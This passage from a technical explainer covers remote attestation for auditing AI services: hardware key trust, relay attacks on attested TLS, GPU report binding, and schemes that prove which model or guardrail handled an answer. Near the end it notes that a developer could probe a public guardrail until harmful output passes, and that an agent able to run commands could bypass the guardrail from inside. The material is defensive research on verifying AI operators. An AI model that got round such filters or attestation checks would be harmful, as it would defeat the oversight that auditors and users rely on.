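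Reading the key out is much more serious, because a person with a copy can sign any measurement on any computer until verifiers stop accepting the key. The designs keep the key from everyone at the data centre, but probably not from the manufacturer. For a Milan processor, AMD's server accepts certificate requests for about 537 million combinations of firmware versions and makes each certificate on demand. It's implausible that AMD stores that many public keys for every chip. The server more likely keeps a secret for each chip from which it can calculate any of the chip's keys, private as well as public. Intel's documentation explicitly describes deriving PCK public keys from stored platform keys, and whoever can do that can presumably derive the private keys too. Intel could then forge a quote without the quoting enclave's own key, by using the PCK to certify a new one.

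Someone who can certify keys can generate one on a laptop, without a chip, and sign a certificate stating that it belongs to a genuine processor. AMD also certifies an alternative kind of key, which it issues to cloud providers to load into their machines.

An operator who possesses the chip controls its power supply, its network and the installation of updates, but is not meant to have access to the key. Keeping the key from the operator depends partly on how the operator behaves. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company running the hypervisor is hostile, but that whoever hosts the hardware won't attack it physically. They add that in today's clouds these are usually the same company.

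### What rests on the manufacturer

An operator that can't extract a key would need the manufacturer's help, or keys stolen from the manufacturer, to forge a report that passes every check. The auditor can therefore rely on the manufacturer as a second party, but has to trust it in four respects and can usefully check only the first.

The design has to be correct, and outsiders can analyse it using the published specifications. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) did so with a mathematical model of the software interface. The messages between a virtual machine and the Secure Processor weren't tied to a particular machine, and the researchers found several ways to exploit this, including one that compromised the integrity of attestation reports. Weerasena, Das and Mishra, one of whom works for AMD, also built a model from AMD's specification in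 *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026). Their paper also describes an earlier Google review of TDX that examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 flaws.

Researchers can't tell from a model whether the silicon matches the specification, so they learn this mostly by attacking real machines. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, found that an attacker could keep Intel's defence against a technique for following a program one instruction at a time switched off. AMD has published part of the Secure Processor's firmware but, according to Shen and Qin, nothing on how the chip protects its fused secret. Outsiders can therefore find flaws in the design but can't establish that none remain.

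Attestation depends on AMD certifying only keys that real chips hold. An auditor can confirm that AMD signed a certificate, but not that a real chip holds the matching key, because a certificate for a key kept on a laptop would look the same. AMD's specification provides no public log of chip certificates like the logs that Tinfoil and WhatsApp use for software.

The manufacturer also has to keep its root and intermediate keys safe. AMD keeps them in hardware security modules, devices that sign with keys without releasing them. Outsiders can't inspect these modules or see every signature they make. Most product generations have their own root, which would limit the damage if a key were stolen, but each root certificate is valid for 25 years.

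Finally, the manufacturer has to resist governments. AMD and Intel are American companies, and a court or security agency might order one of them to certify a key and keep the order secret. Reports signed with that key would pass all six checks if their contents were right. Asad and colleagues list what SEV-SNP's users must trust AMD to do, including keeping its root keys secure and serving authentic certificates, but they don't discuss government orders. The risk may be remote for a business auditing its AI supplier, but it would matter far more if one government wanted to use the reports to check an AI developer that another government was protecting.

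## Freshness, connection and location: whether the report is about this machine, now

All six checks can succeed on a report that came from a different machine. To confirm that a report is about this machine, now, an auditor needs three properties that are easy to confuse. A report is fresh if the chip signed it after the verifier's challenge. It is bound to a connection if the machine that produced it is also at the other end of the encrypted channel. It is located if it shows where the machine is. The nonce in the sixth check establishes freshness, but not the other two properties.

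### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

RFC 9334 describes two other ways to show freshness, which Sokolov lists alongside nonces. In one, the machine writes the time into the report, and the verifier rejects any report older than, say, five minutes. One report can then serve many verifiers, but they all have to trust the clock. An operator who controls the clock could set it a month ahead, collect reports while the approved software is running, and present them a month later from a machine that runs something else.

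An epoch identifier is a new value that a distributor sends to every machine at intervals, perhaps once an hour. Each machine includes the latest value in its reports. If nobody can predict the values, a report that contains this hour's value is at most an hour old. The verifier has to trust the distributor not to give the operator future values early. A nonce avoids both the possible hour's delay and the need to trust a distributor, because the verifier chooses it, but it requires a new report for every challenge.

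Getting a new report takes time. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) quotes measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems. Opening an encrypted connection and receiving a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on an AMD machine and 1,020 on an Intel one, and checking the Intel report took another 340. A plain network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. A service with millions of short connections therefore has a reason to reuse old reports, but an auditor can wait a second for a new one.

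As Sardar notes, even a fresh report describes the machine's state only at the moment of signing, so an auditor who keeps a connection open for hours has to request another.

### Relaying a genuine report

Suppose the operator has two machines. Machine A runs the approved software with "filter=on", and machine B runs it with "filter=off". The auditor connects to B and sends the nonce 582913. B forwards the nonce to A, as if B were the verifier. A's chip signs a report containing 83 and 582913, and B passes this report to the auditor. The report is genuine, fresh and accurate, but it describes A, while the auditor's next messages go to B. The operator hasn't forged anything or stolen a key. One approved machine could answer this way for a hundred unapproved ones.

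Bryan Parno described a version of this in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. In it, malware on a user's computer forwards the challenge to a security chip that the attacker holds elsewhere, and the user believes the answer came from their own computer.

The defence is channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines as ensuring that the party on the secure channel is the one that underwent attestation. The usual method relies on the 64 bytes of report data that the virtual machine supplies. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their product, Cocos AI, did this. Cocos AI lets several parties compute on private data inside a confidential virtual machine. For each connection, the client chooses a random nonce and the virtual machine generates a new key pair. The virtual machine then sets

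report data = SHA3-512(public key followed by nonce)

This hash function outputs 512 bits, which exactly fills the 64 bytes. The client recomputes the hash using the public key that the server presents on the connection, and rejects the report if the result differs from the hash in the report.

A report of this kind from A contains the hash of A's public key, even when B relays it. B can present that key as its own, but can't produce the signature that proves it holds the matching private key. B can still forward the encrypted traffic to A unread, but then the auditor is talking to A.

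The defence fails if B obtains A's private key. The chip signs the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so a valid report doesn't show that A generated its key properly or that A has the only copy. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list several ways for another party to learn the key, including faulty software and a poor source of random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return values that weren't random enough while signalling success, although the paper doesn't claim that anyone has used this flaw against a real system. In an audit, the operator has a simpler way to get the key, because it wrote the program and could have made it hand over a copy. The binding would then be worthless even if the hardware worked perfectly, so an auditor has to read the code that handles the key.

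### Seven bindings in TLS

Most encrypted internet connections use the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to it. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret number without sending it.

In a toy version, both sides know the numbers 5 and 97. The client picks a secret, 6, and sends 5^6 mod 97 = 8. The server picks 4 and sends 5^4 mod 97 = 43. The client computes 43^6 mod 97 = 22, and the server computes 8^4 mod 97 = 22. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper to find the shared number from the two that were sent. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared number and the messages exchanged so far. The server also signs those messages with its private key, to show that it is the machine the client wanted.

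Now suppose B has a copy of A's private key. B forwards the client's opening message to A unchanged, and A computes 22 as the shared number and issues a report. B passes the report to the client but sends its own number, 5^3 mod 97 = 28, in place of A's, and signs the handshake with A's key. The client and B now share 28^6 mod 97 = 27, so B can read everything the client sends. The client accepts the report because it contains the right nonce and public key. If the report had also covered the shared number, the client would have expected 27, found 22 and closed the connection.

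Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven values that a server could put in the report data when it sends the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed relaying. The last column follows from what each value contains:

| | Report data | Used in | What B needs in order to relay |
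|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, originally | A machine that will answer |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | | The same |
| 3 | An "early exporter", computed from the client's opening message | | The same |
| 4 | The server's public key | | The server's private key |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | | A machine that will answer |
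| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification | The server's private key |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An early proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | The server's private key |

The early exporter doesn't help in an ordinary first connection, even though TLS itself produces it. It contains no secret there, so A computes the same value as the client when B forwards the opening message.

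The study grades bindings by the secret they cover. Level 1 covers the shared number, here 22 or 27. Level 2 covers the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and level 3 covers the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards. Each level implies the ones below it. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the products reached even level 1. Sardar and colleagues propose a change to the server's signature that would reach level 2, and conclude that no report sent during the handshake can reach level 3. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that this is because the key for the data doesn't exist yet when the server sends the report.

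### How serious the flaw is

The result for bindings 4, 6 and 7 depends on a stolen key. According to the minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the IETF's working group on attested TLS (*SEAT Working Group meeting*), Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only a leak of this particular key. Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack works, and that a key could leak briefly or through the process that supplies it.

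According to the vulnerability's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker must first extract the key through physical access to the server, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The entry covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, although press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also mentioned the vulnerability in connection with Meta's and Edgeless Systems' products.

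Sardar and colleagues point out that the flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than several published attacks on the chips, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison supports their claim less than it seems to, because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score and an attacker might need one of the other attacks to steal the key. Their count of critical flaws also includes one in Contrast whose title concerns substituted software images, which is a problem with measurement rather than the connection.

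For a customer of a reputable cloud, the flaw therefore removes a second line of defence but leaves the first in place. It is more serious for an auditor, because the operator under audit has physical access to the server.

### What the vendors and the IETF changed

The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding and wrote that their protocol's security depended entirely on the key staying inside the TEE. They planned to adopt the level 2 fix and then explore sending reports after the handshake. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories. In one, it reported that its verifier could accept an AMD report with empty or missing report data. Such a report doesn't show that it is recent or that it belongs to the current connection.

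Other projects abandoned the design. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July, and Privasys, another vendor, moved to sending reports after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. However, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online list of security flaws, lists CVE-2026-100835 as affecting only versions of Contrast older than 1.16.0, which suggests that Edgeless Systems has since fixed it. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues take this as a reason to use formal tools as well as manual review.

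The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group has been slower to choose. Its charter forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation, and Sardar argues that any secure design for sending reports during the handshake would need such changes. IETF's *SEAT* records that Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, said in November 2025 that nothing was excluded yet. At the March meeting, the chairs wanted the group to adopt a document on use cases before any protocol. Six participants thought the document was ready, none disagreed and 13 had no opinion. One proposal for sending reports during the handshake was withdrawn in July, but a later proposal that extends it, Sheffer (2026), *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, was still active that month.

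Sardar now favours sending the report after the handshake. Sardar had earlier recommended sending it during the handshake, writing in an abstract for a Linux conference that this offered "high security via formal verification" and less delay. To send it afterwards, both sides finish the handshake and derive a value from its secrets, and the server then puts this value in its report. A relayed report would contain the value from A's connection, not the client's. The client must send nothing sensitive until it has checked the report. Google, Microsoft and SCONE, a confidential computing platform, already use this order.

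Jonathan Hoyland, who has analysed the IETF mechanism that this proposal uses, told the March meeting that the mechanism doesn't link successive reports on one connection to each other. An auditor who requests a second report an hour later therefore has no guarantee from the protocol that the same device produced both.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a third approach. The server produces a report about its contribution to the shared number, the 43 in the toy example. A gate on the client's side lets the opening message through, then holds back everything else until the report passes, or drops the held messages if it fails. TLS doesn't change, and the server can prepare the report while the handshake continues.

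Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential computing software, recommends checking the machine before opening any connection and then giving it a secret to identify itself with. This prevents simple relaying, but anyone who can extract a TLS key from a TEE can presumably extract this secret too. Van Lare also claims that the method stops an attacker from diverting the connection to another location because an impostor machine could not pass attestation, but an impostor with a genuine chip and the approved software would pass.

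### The same software on somebody else's machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), found this kind of diversion in designs that send a report in place of the server's ordinary certificate. Without the certificate, which identifies the server, the client can learn only what software is running there, so an attacker can redirect the client to a different server.

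Redirection to an identical machine can be harmful because the manufacturers' guarantees do not cover some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt memory to defeat someone who removes the memory chips and reads them, but explicitly exclude someone who inserts a device between the processor and its memory. Researchers have built such devices for less than $1,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes one that takes minutes to install and can forge Intel TDX reports. The manufacturers in effect assume that the machine is in a guarded building, but a report contains no evidence that it is.

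Reports identify the chip. AMD's contain the chip ID unless the operator hides it, and Intel's either contain a similar number, the Protected Platform Identifier, or allow Intel to recover it. Neither number shows where the chip is, and the operator can move the server without changing it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish lists of their chips' identifiers, which would amount to vouching for the chips' location.

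Timing the reply doesn't help much either. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the time a chip takes to produce a report varies by only 20 milliseconds, that variation could hide a round trip to a machine 2,000 kilometres away.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues rely on the cloud provider as a disinterested party that would lose more from tampering with its own servers than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable when the AI company rents its machines from someone else. If the company owns the data centre, even perfect evidence of location would only confirm that the party under audit has physical control of the server.

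### One report, bound and unbound

Suppose the operator tells the auditor that server 17, in its main data centre, runs the approved software. The auditor connects to the address for server 17, sends the number 582913, and receives a valid, fresh report with the measurement 83.

| What the auditor wants to conclude | If the report is unbound | If it is bound but unlocated |
|---|---|---|
| The machine on this connection runs the approved software | May be false, because another machine may have made the report | Supported, if the machine's private key hasn't leaked |
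| Only that software can read the auditor's test prompts | May be false | Supported on the same condition, if the software doesn't pass them on |
| This machine is server 17, in the main data centre | May be false | May be false, because any genuine chip running the same software would pass |
| Nobody has attached a device to its memory | May be false | May be false, in which case the first two conclusions may be false too |
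| A hundred such reports mean a hundred approved machines | May be false, because one machine may have signed them all | May be false, unless the reports show a hundred different chip IDs |
| Customers' requests go to this machine | May be false | May be false, because the binding covers only the auditor's connection |

The auditor can partly address the problem in the last row without knowing where any machine is. If every customer's app requires a bound report before it sends a request, the operator can't simply show the auditor one machine and send the customers to another. But in many AI services the operator also writes the app, so it could leave out this check.

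## Attesting an AI workload: from the processor to the model's answer

The measurement 83 describes software that a processor loaded at start-up. But GPUs do most of the arithmetic for a large model, the weights usually arrive after launch, and the model answers a customer's question even later. An auditor who wants to know which model gave a particular answer therefore needs evidence about the GPU, the weights and the answer as well as the virtual machine.

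### A private request from start to finish

Suppose an AI developer rents machines from a cloud company. It wants to hide its weights from the cloud company, and its customers want to hide their prompts from both. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how such a service starts, and the customer's software then makes its own checks:

1. The developer builds a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy on which machines may receive the decryption key.
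2. The cloud company switches the GPU into its protected mode, which NVIDIA calls Confidential Computing mode, and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures it.
3. The GPU's firmware and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on secret keys through the same kind of exchange as in the toy version of TLS.
4. A verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects a report from the processor and another from the GPU, both tied to that nonce.
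5. The verifier checks both reports. If they pass, a key-release service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU and starts accepting requests.
7. The customer's software checks a combined report of its own. It also confirms that the processor's report covers the public key of the connection.
8. The customer's software sends the prompt, and the answer returns over the same connection.

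The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared region called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the driver and the GPU also keep a message counter, so the GPU rejects data that the hypervisor has altered or sent twice. Protected mode disables the GPU's debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so a verifier needs to check that the GPU isn't in that mode.

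In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine holds the weights and prompts unencrypted before re-encrypting them for the GPU. A break in the processor's TEE therefore exposes them, even if the GPU is secure. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) contrasts this design with one in which only the accelerator can decrypt the data and the processor passes it on still encrypted.

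Key release protects the developer, because a machine with the wrong software never receives the key. It gives an auditor much less assurance. If the developer is the company under audit, it wrote the release policy, so the release shows only that the machine met the company's own conditions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model provider and an application that logs its own traffic among the threats the design doesn't protect against. The auditor therefore has to check the reports against reference values that it has reason to accept, as a careful customer would in step 7.

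### The GPU's key and report

NVIDIA fuses a private device identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. This key signs a certificate for the GPU's attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security analysis of NVIDIA's design, describes a chain of five certificates, one each for the attestation key, the device, the authority that provisioned the device, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root. The verifier gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from the driver. As with a processor's report, a remote auditor should use its own copy of the root.

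The verifier then reads the driver and VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) versions from the report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), it uses these versions to request the matching reference values from NVIDIA, then compares each measurement in the report with those values.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can also do the checking and return a signed verdict. The service runs in its own enclave, and NVIDIA collects the unique identity of each GPU it checks. A customer can run a local verifier instead, but Intel (2026) notes that the local version still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An auditor who checks locally therefore still has to trust the data NVIDIA supplies.

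Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two GPUs. For each one, it gives the hardware type, a unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, the nonce, and whether debugging is disabled, but no field identifies the AI model. The GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so a verifier would need a revocation check to learn that a key was no longer good.

The GPU's report also doesn't cover the driver. The security company CENSUS tested a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud, and described this gap in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads. A malicious driver could load approved firmware and still interfere with the key exchange in step 3. The virtual machine's measurement therefore has to cover the driver, either directly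 or through a measured check of the disk.

CENSUS found a similar dependence in the setting that lets the GPU accept work. After each restart, the virtual machine had to set the GPU to "ready", a state that the GPU's report didn't record. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. To confirm this on the machine that CENSUS tested, an auditor would have to check in the virtual machine's code that it waited for attestation to succeed before setting the GPU to "ready".

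### Joining the two reports

If both reports contain the nonce 582913, both are fresh, but the processor and the GPU may still be in different computers, because anyone can send the same number to two machines. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, accepts the two reports together, checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and puts both verdicts in one signed result. However, Intel describes the two reports as independent evidence and allows the GPU to be in a remote server.

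*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a 2026 design for machines with untrusted owners, ties the GPU's attestation report to the processor's. The virtual machine fetches the GPU's report first and puts it in the report data field of the processor's report, presumably as a hash, since that field holds only 64 bytes. Nobody can then swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the processor's signature, but the signature still doesn't show that the GPU is attached to the machine.

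That evidence has to come from the virtual machine's software. If measured code agrees on keys with a GPU and checks that GPU's report before sending it any data, an auditor who accepts the measurement can also accept the link between the virtual machine and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running AI services on clusters of confidential machines, accordingly treats the processor as the trust anchor for the whole system.

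The join between the processor's report and the GPU's report fails when somebody can forge the processor's report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues could do this with a key they had extracted from an Intel machine. They then presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and the checks accepted it. This let them run a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. Both applications relied on dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX.

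Someone who can forge the processor's report doesn't need to break NVIDIA's keys, because they can borrow a report from any genuine GPU. The GPU's report therefore isn't an independent safeguard. Nesting the reports wouldn't stop this, since a forger also chooses the report data. An auditor who collects reports from every machine at once could notice the same GPU identifier twice, but would miss a borrowed GPU that appeared only once.

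Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have since proposed a common format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A July version added a field for the purpose of a GPU's report, so that nobody can pass off a result from routine data-centre checks as one for a confidential workload. Kostal and colleagues expect a customer to release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted, but the binding field is optional. An auditor who relies on it would need to know how the verifier determined its value. The document is still an individual draft.

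Chuang and colleagues report that operators of TEE services seem to have moved towards checks on location and lists of approved processors. These measures make it harder to use a stolen key from an unknown machine, but they don't link a GPU to a processor.

### Models that need several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, and some papers give the impression that such models can't run in protected mode. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected mode didn't support multiple GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that the NVLink connections between H100s were unprotected, so data had to travel through the host, and that no cloud provider offered the newer B100 in protected mode.

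Those limits are out of date. NVIDIA's current documentation supports the following:

| GPU | Most GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | NVLink traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Eight, in a mode called Protected PCIe | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Eight | Encrypted |
| RTX Pro 6000 | One | Not applicable |

Multi-GPU support for the B200 is recent. NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver listed the B200 for one GPU at a time, and a user on the company's forum later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. For machines that run containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires every GPU on the host to be in protected mode and assigned to the same virtual machine.

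The unencrypted links on the older H100 and H200 matter more in an audit than in an ordinary cloud contract, because the operator could try to attach equipment to them. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which excludes models split across several GPUs. A model that needs more GPUs than one virtual machine can hold has to run on several virtual machines, so an auditor would need reports from all of them and evidence of how they connect.

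Protected mode no longer slows AI workloads much. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning it on reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters on B300 GPUs, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. These are the manufacturer's own figures for one model, but they make it hard for an operator to argue that protected mode is too slow.

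### Which model is running

The GPU's report doesn't identify the model, so evidence of which model is running has to come through the virtual machine. Tinfoil, for example, includes a hash of the weights in a measured configuration file.

A hash identifies one exact file, but companies often serve several versions of a model under one name. One reason is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A 4-bit version can use only 16 different values, say from −1.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, so a weight of 0.73 becomes 0.8. The new file has an unrelated hash, so an auditor who approved the original can't tell from the hash whether the new file was made from it. An operator could therefore claim that a different model is the quantised version.

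*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes quantising the model inside a TEE. The TEE hashes the original weights, quantises them, hashes the result and publishes an attestation report covering both hashes. This proves that the quantised model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so an auditor concerned about safety would do better to test the version that customers use.

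The same weights can also behave differently under different serving settings, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each request), how randomly the model chooses its words, and any small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a system for a funding agency to score applications with a language model. The system's record identifies the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. It also has separate hashes for the submitted document and the cleaned-up text that the model received, because software could remove or change a passage before the text reaches the model.

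### Tying an answer to a report

Attestation usually happens once, when a service starts. A TLS connection bound to that attestation lets a customer conclude that an answer came from the attested machine, but it gives them little evidence to show an auditor. Both ends of the connection hold the keys that authenticate its data, so the customer could have made up the transcript.

The program can put a hash of the prompt and the answer in the report data so that a third party can check them. Suppose the prompt's digest is 20 and the answer's is 34. In the toy hash, H(20, 34) = 1203 mod 97 = 39, and the processor signs 39 along with the measurement 83. If the operator later substitutes an answer with digest 35, the auditor computes H(20, 35) = 1220 mod 97 = 56, which doesn't match the signed 39, and rejects the answer.

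The processor doesn't check that 39 stands for an answer, so the auditor has to read the program and confirm that it puts nothing but this kind of hash in the report data, and only for answers the model actually gave. Once the auditor has confirmed this, the report shows that the program with measurement 83 produced this answer to this prompt.

An auditor can't always check an answer by running the approved model on the same prompt and comparing results, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Sokolov points out that even fixing the random seed may not be enough, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and get a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A small difference of this kind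 can change which word the model picks. A report that covers the answer shows where the answer came from even if nobody can reproduce it.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for the case where the AI company won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test questions. If the company saw the questions, it could train the model to answer them.

The TEE first generates a key pair and produces a report covering its public key. The company and the auditor check this report. The company then sends its encrypted weights to the TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test program. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the TEE. It releases a single score and a report covering the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program, and publishes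 them in a transparency log. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE loads only weights that match the hash in the log. Each answer comes with a report linking it to the model, the score and the prompt.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU, using a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions, summaries and potentially toxic conversations. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with two unprotected processor set-ups and with a GPU running the unquantised model:

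| | Enclave, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Each token cost about 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on the unprotected four-core machine, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost, but that is for the unprotected processor. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU comes from using a processor for work that suits a GPU, so it is a poor measure of the cost of attestation. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to have an overhead of about five times. NVIDIA's more recent figures suggest that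 the overhead could be far lower, although they don't include loading the model or running the audit protocol.

If the root of trust were sound, an auditor could conclude that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a test, and that a given answer came from the same model. The auditor wouldn't need to see the weights or trust the company to report the score honestly. The score would still cover only the behaviour the questions tested. The link between an answer and the score doesn't include serving settings, so the auditor would have to find them in the measured software or the prompt to know that customers get the model under the same conditions as the test.

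The root of trust in this case is AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which makes the TEE, signs its reports and runs the machines. The design would also work on Intel or AMD hardware, but the prototype wasn't tested on either.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A full audit has to be repeated whenever the model changes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove only that an answer passed through a particular safety filter, or guardrail. It addresses the risk that developers who offer AI agents on services such as Telegram may falsely claim to use a guardrail.

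The TEE measures an open-source wrapper program that includes the guardrail. The developer then loads a private agent into the TEE, and the wrapper controls the agent's inputs and outputs. The report contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code without seeing the agent.

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and changed a byte of the report and the text of the response a hundred times each. The user's check caught every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

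The AI models ran outside the TEE. The agent sent its requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the content guardrail sent text to a copy of Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, on an outside service. The report covers the code that makes these calls. It can show that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but the user has to trust that the outside service ran Llama Guard.

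Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as "proof of safety". Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Since the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test harmful responses against a copy until some get through. And because the TEE doesn't measure the agent, an agent that can run commands could bypass the guardrail from inside. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts that can't run as code, and asking for guardrails that the research community has tested.

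An auditor with a sound root of trust could conclude that this version of the wrapper handled this message and response, and followed its published steps. For each answer that came with a report, this would be direct evidence that the AI company had filtered the request, as it had promised to do every time. It wouldn't show which model produced the answer or whether the filter was effective.

### An agent's record of its actions

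An AI agent may also send payments or change files, and an auditor may want to know who authorised these actions. In Sokolov's experiment with an emulated chip, the record described one such action, its authorisation and its outcome.

Sokolov gives the results names that a non-specialist could use. The report on the correct state was "attested", the one with a different model hash was "contested", and the old one was "expired". The check on the forged record stopped before reaching a verdict on the machine. The action gets a separate verdict of "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". Sokolov is most interested in actions that are authorised but contested, where the agent's record looks clean but the machine wasn't running the approved software.

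The experiment tested only authorised actions, with an invented record and a minimal verifier. Sokolov calls placing application data in a signed report a standard technique, and doesn't claim to have invented the mechanism.

On a real chip with a sound root of trust, an auditor could conclude that a machine in this measured state had committed to this outcome after receiving the nonce, and that nobody had changed the outcome since. The accuracy of the outcome would depend on the agent's software. If that software sent $1,000 but recorded a payment of $100, the chip would sign a hash of the false record, and the auditor could discover the error only by examining the software or asking the bank.

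## What a valid report establishes and what it leaves open

Every conclusion an auditor could draw from these designs depended on a sound root of trust. For a report that passes the verifier's six checks, the claim in full is:

*If the attestation key has signed only inside genuine hardware, and that hardware and its firmware work as designed, then a chip of this type and firmware version started software with this hash, in an environment that answered this challenge.*

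The "if" half contains three conditions, and the verifier can test each of them only in part:

| | Condition | What the verifier can test | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
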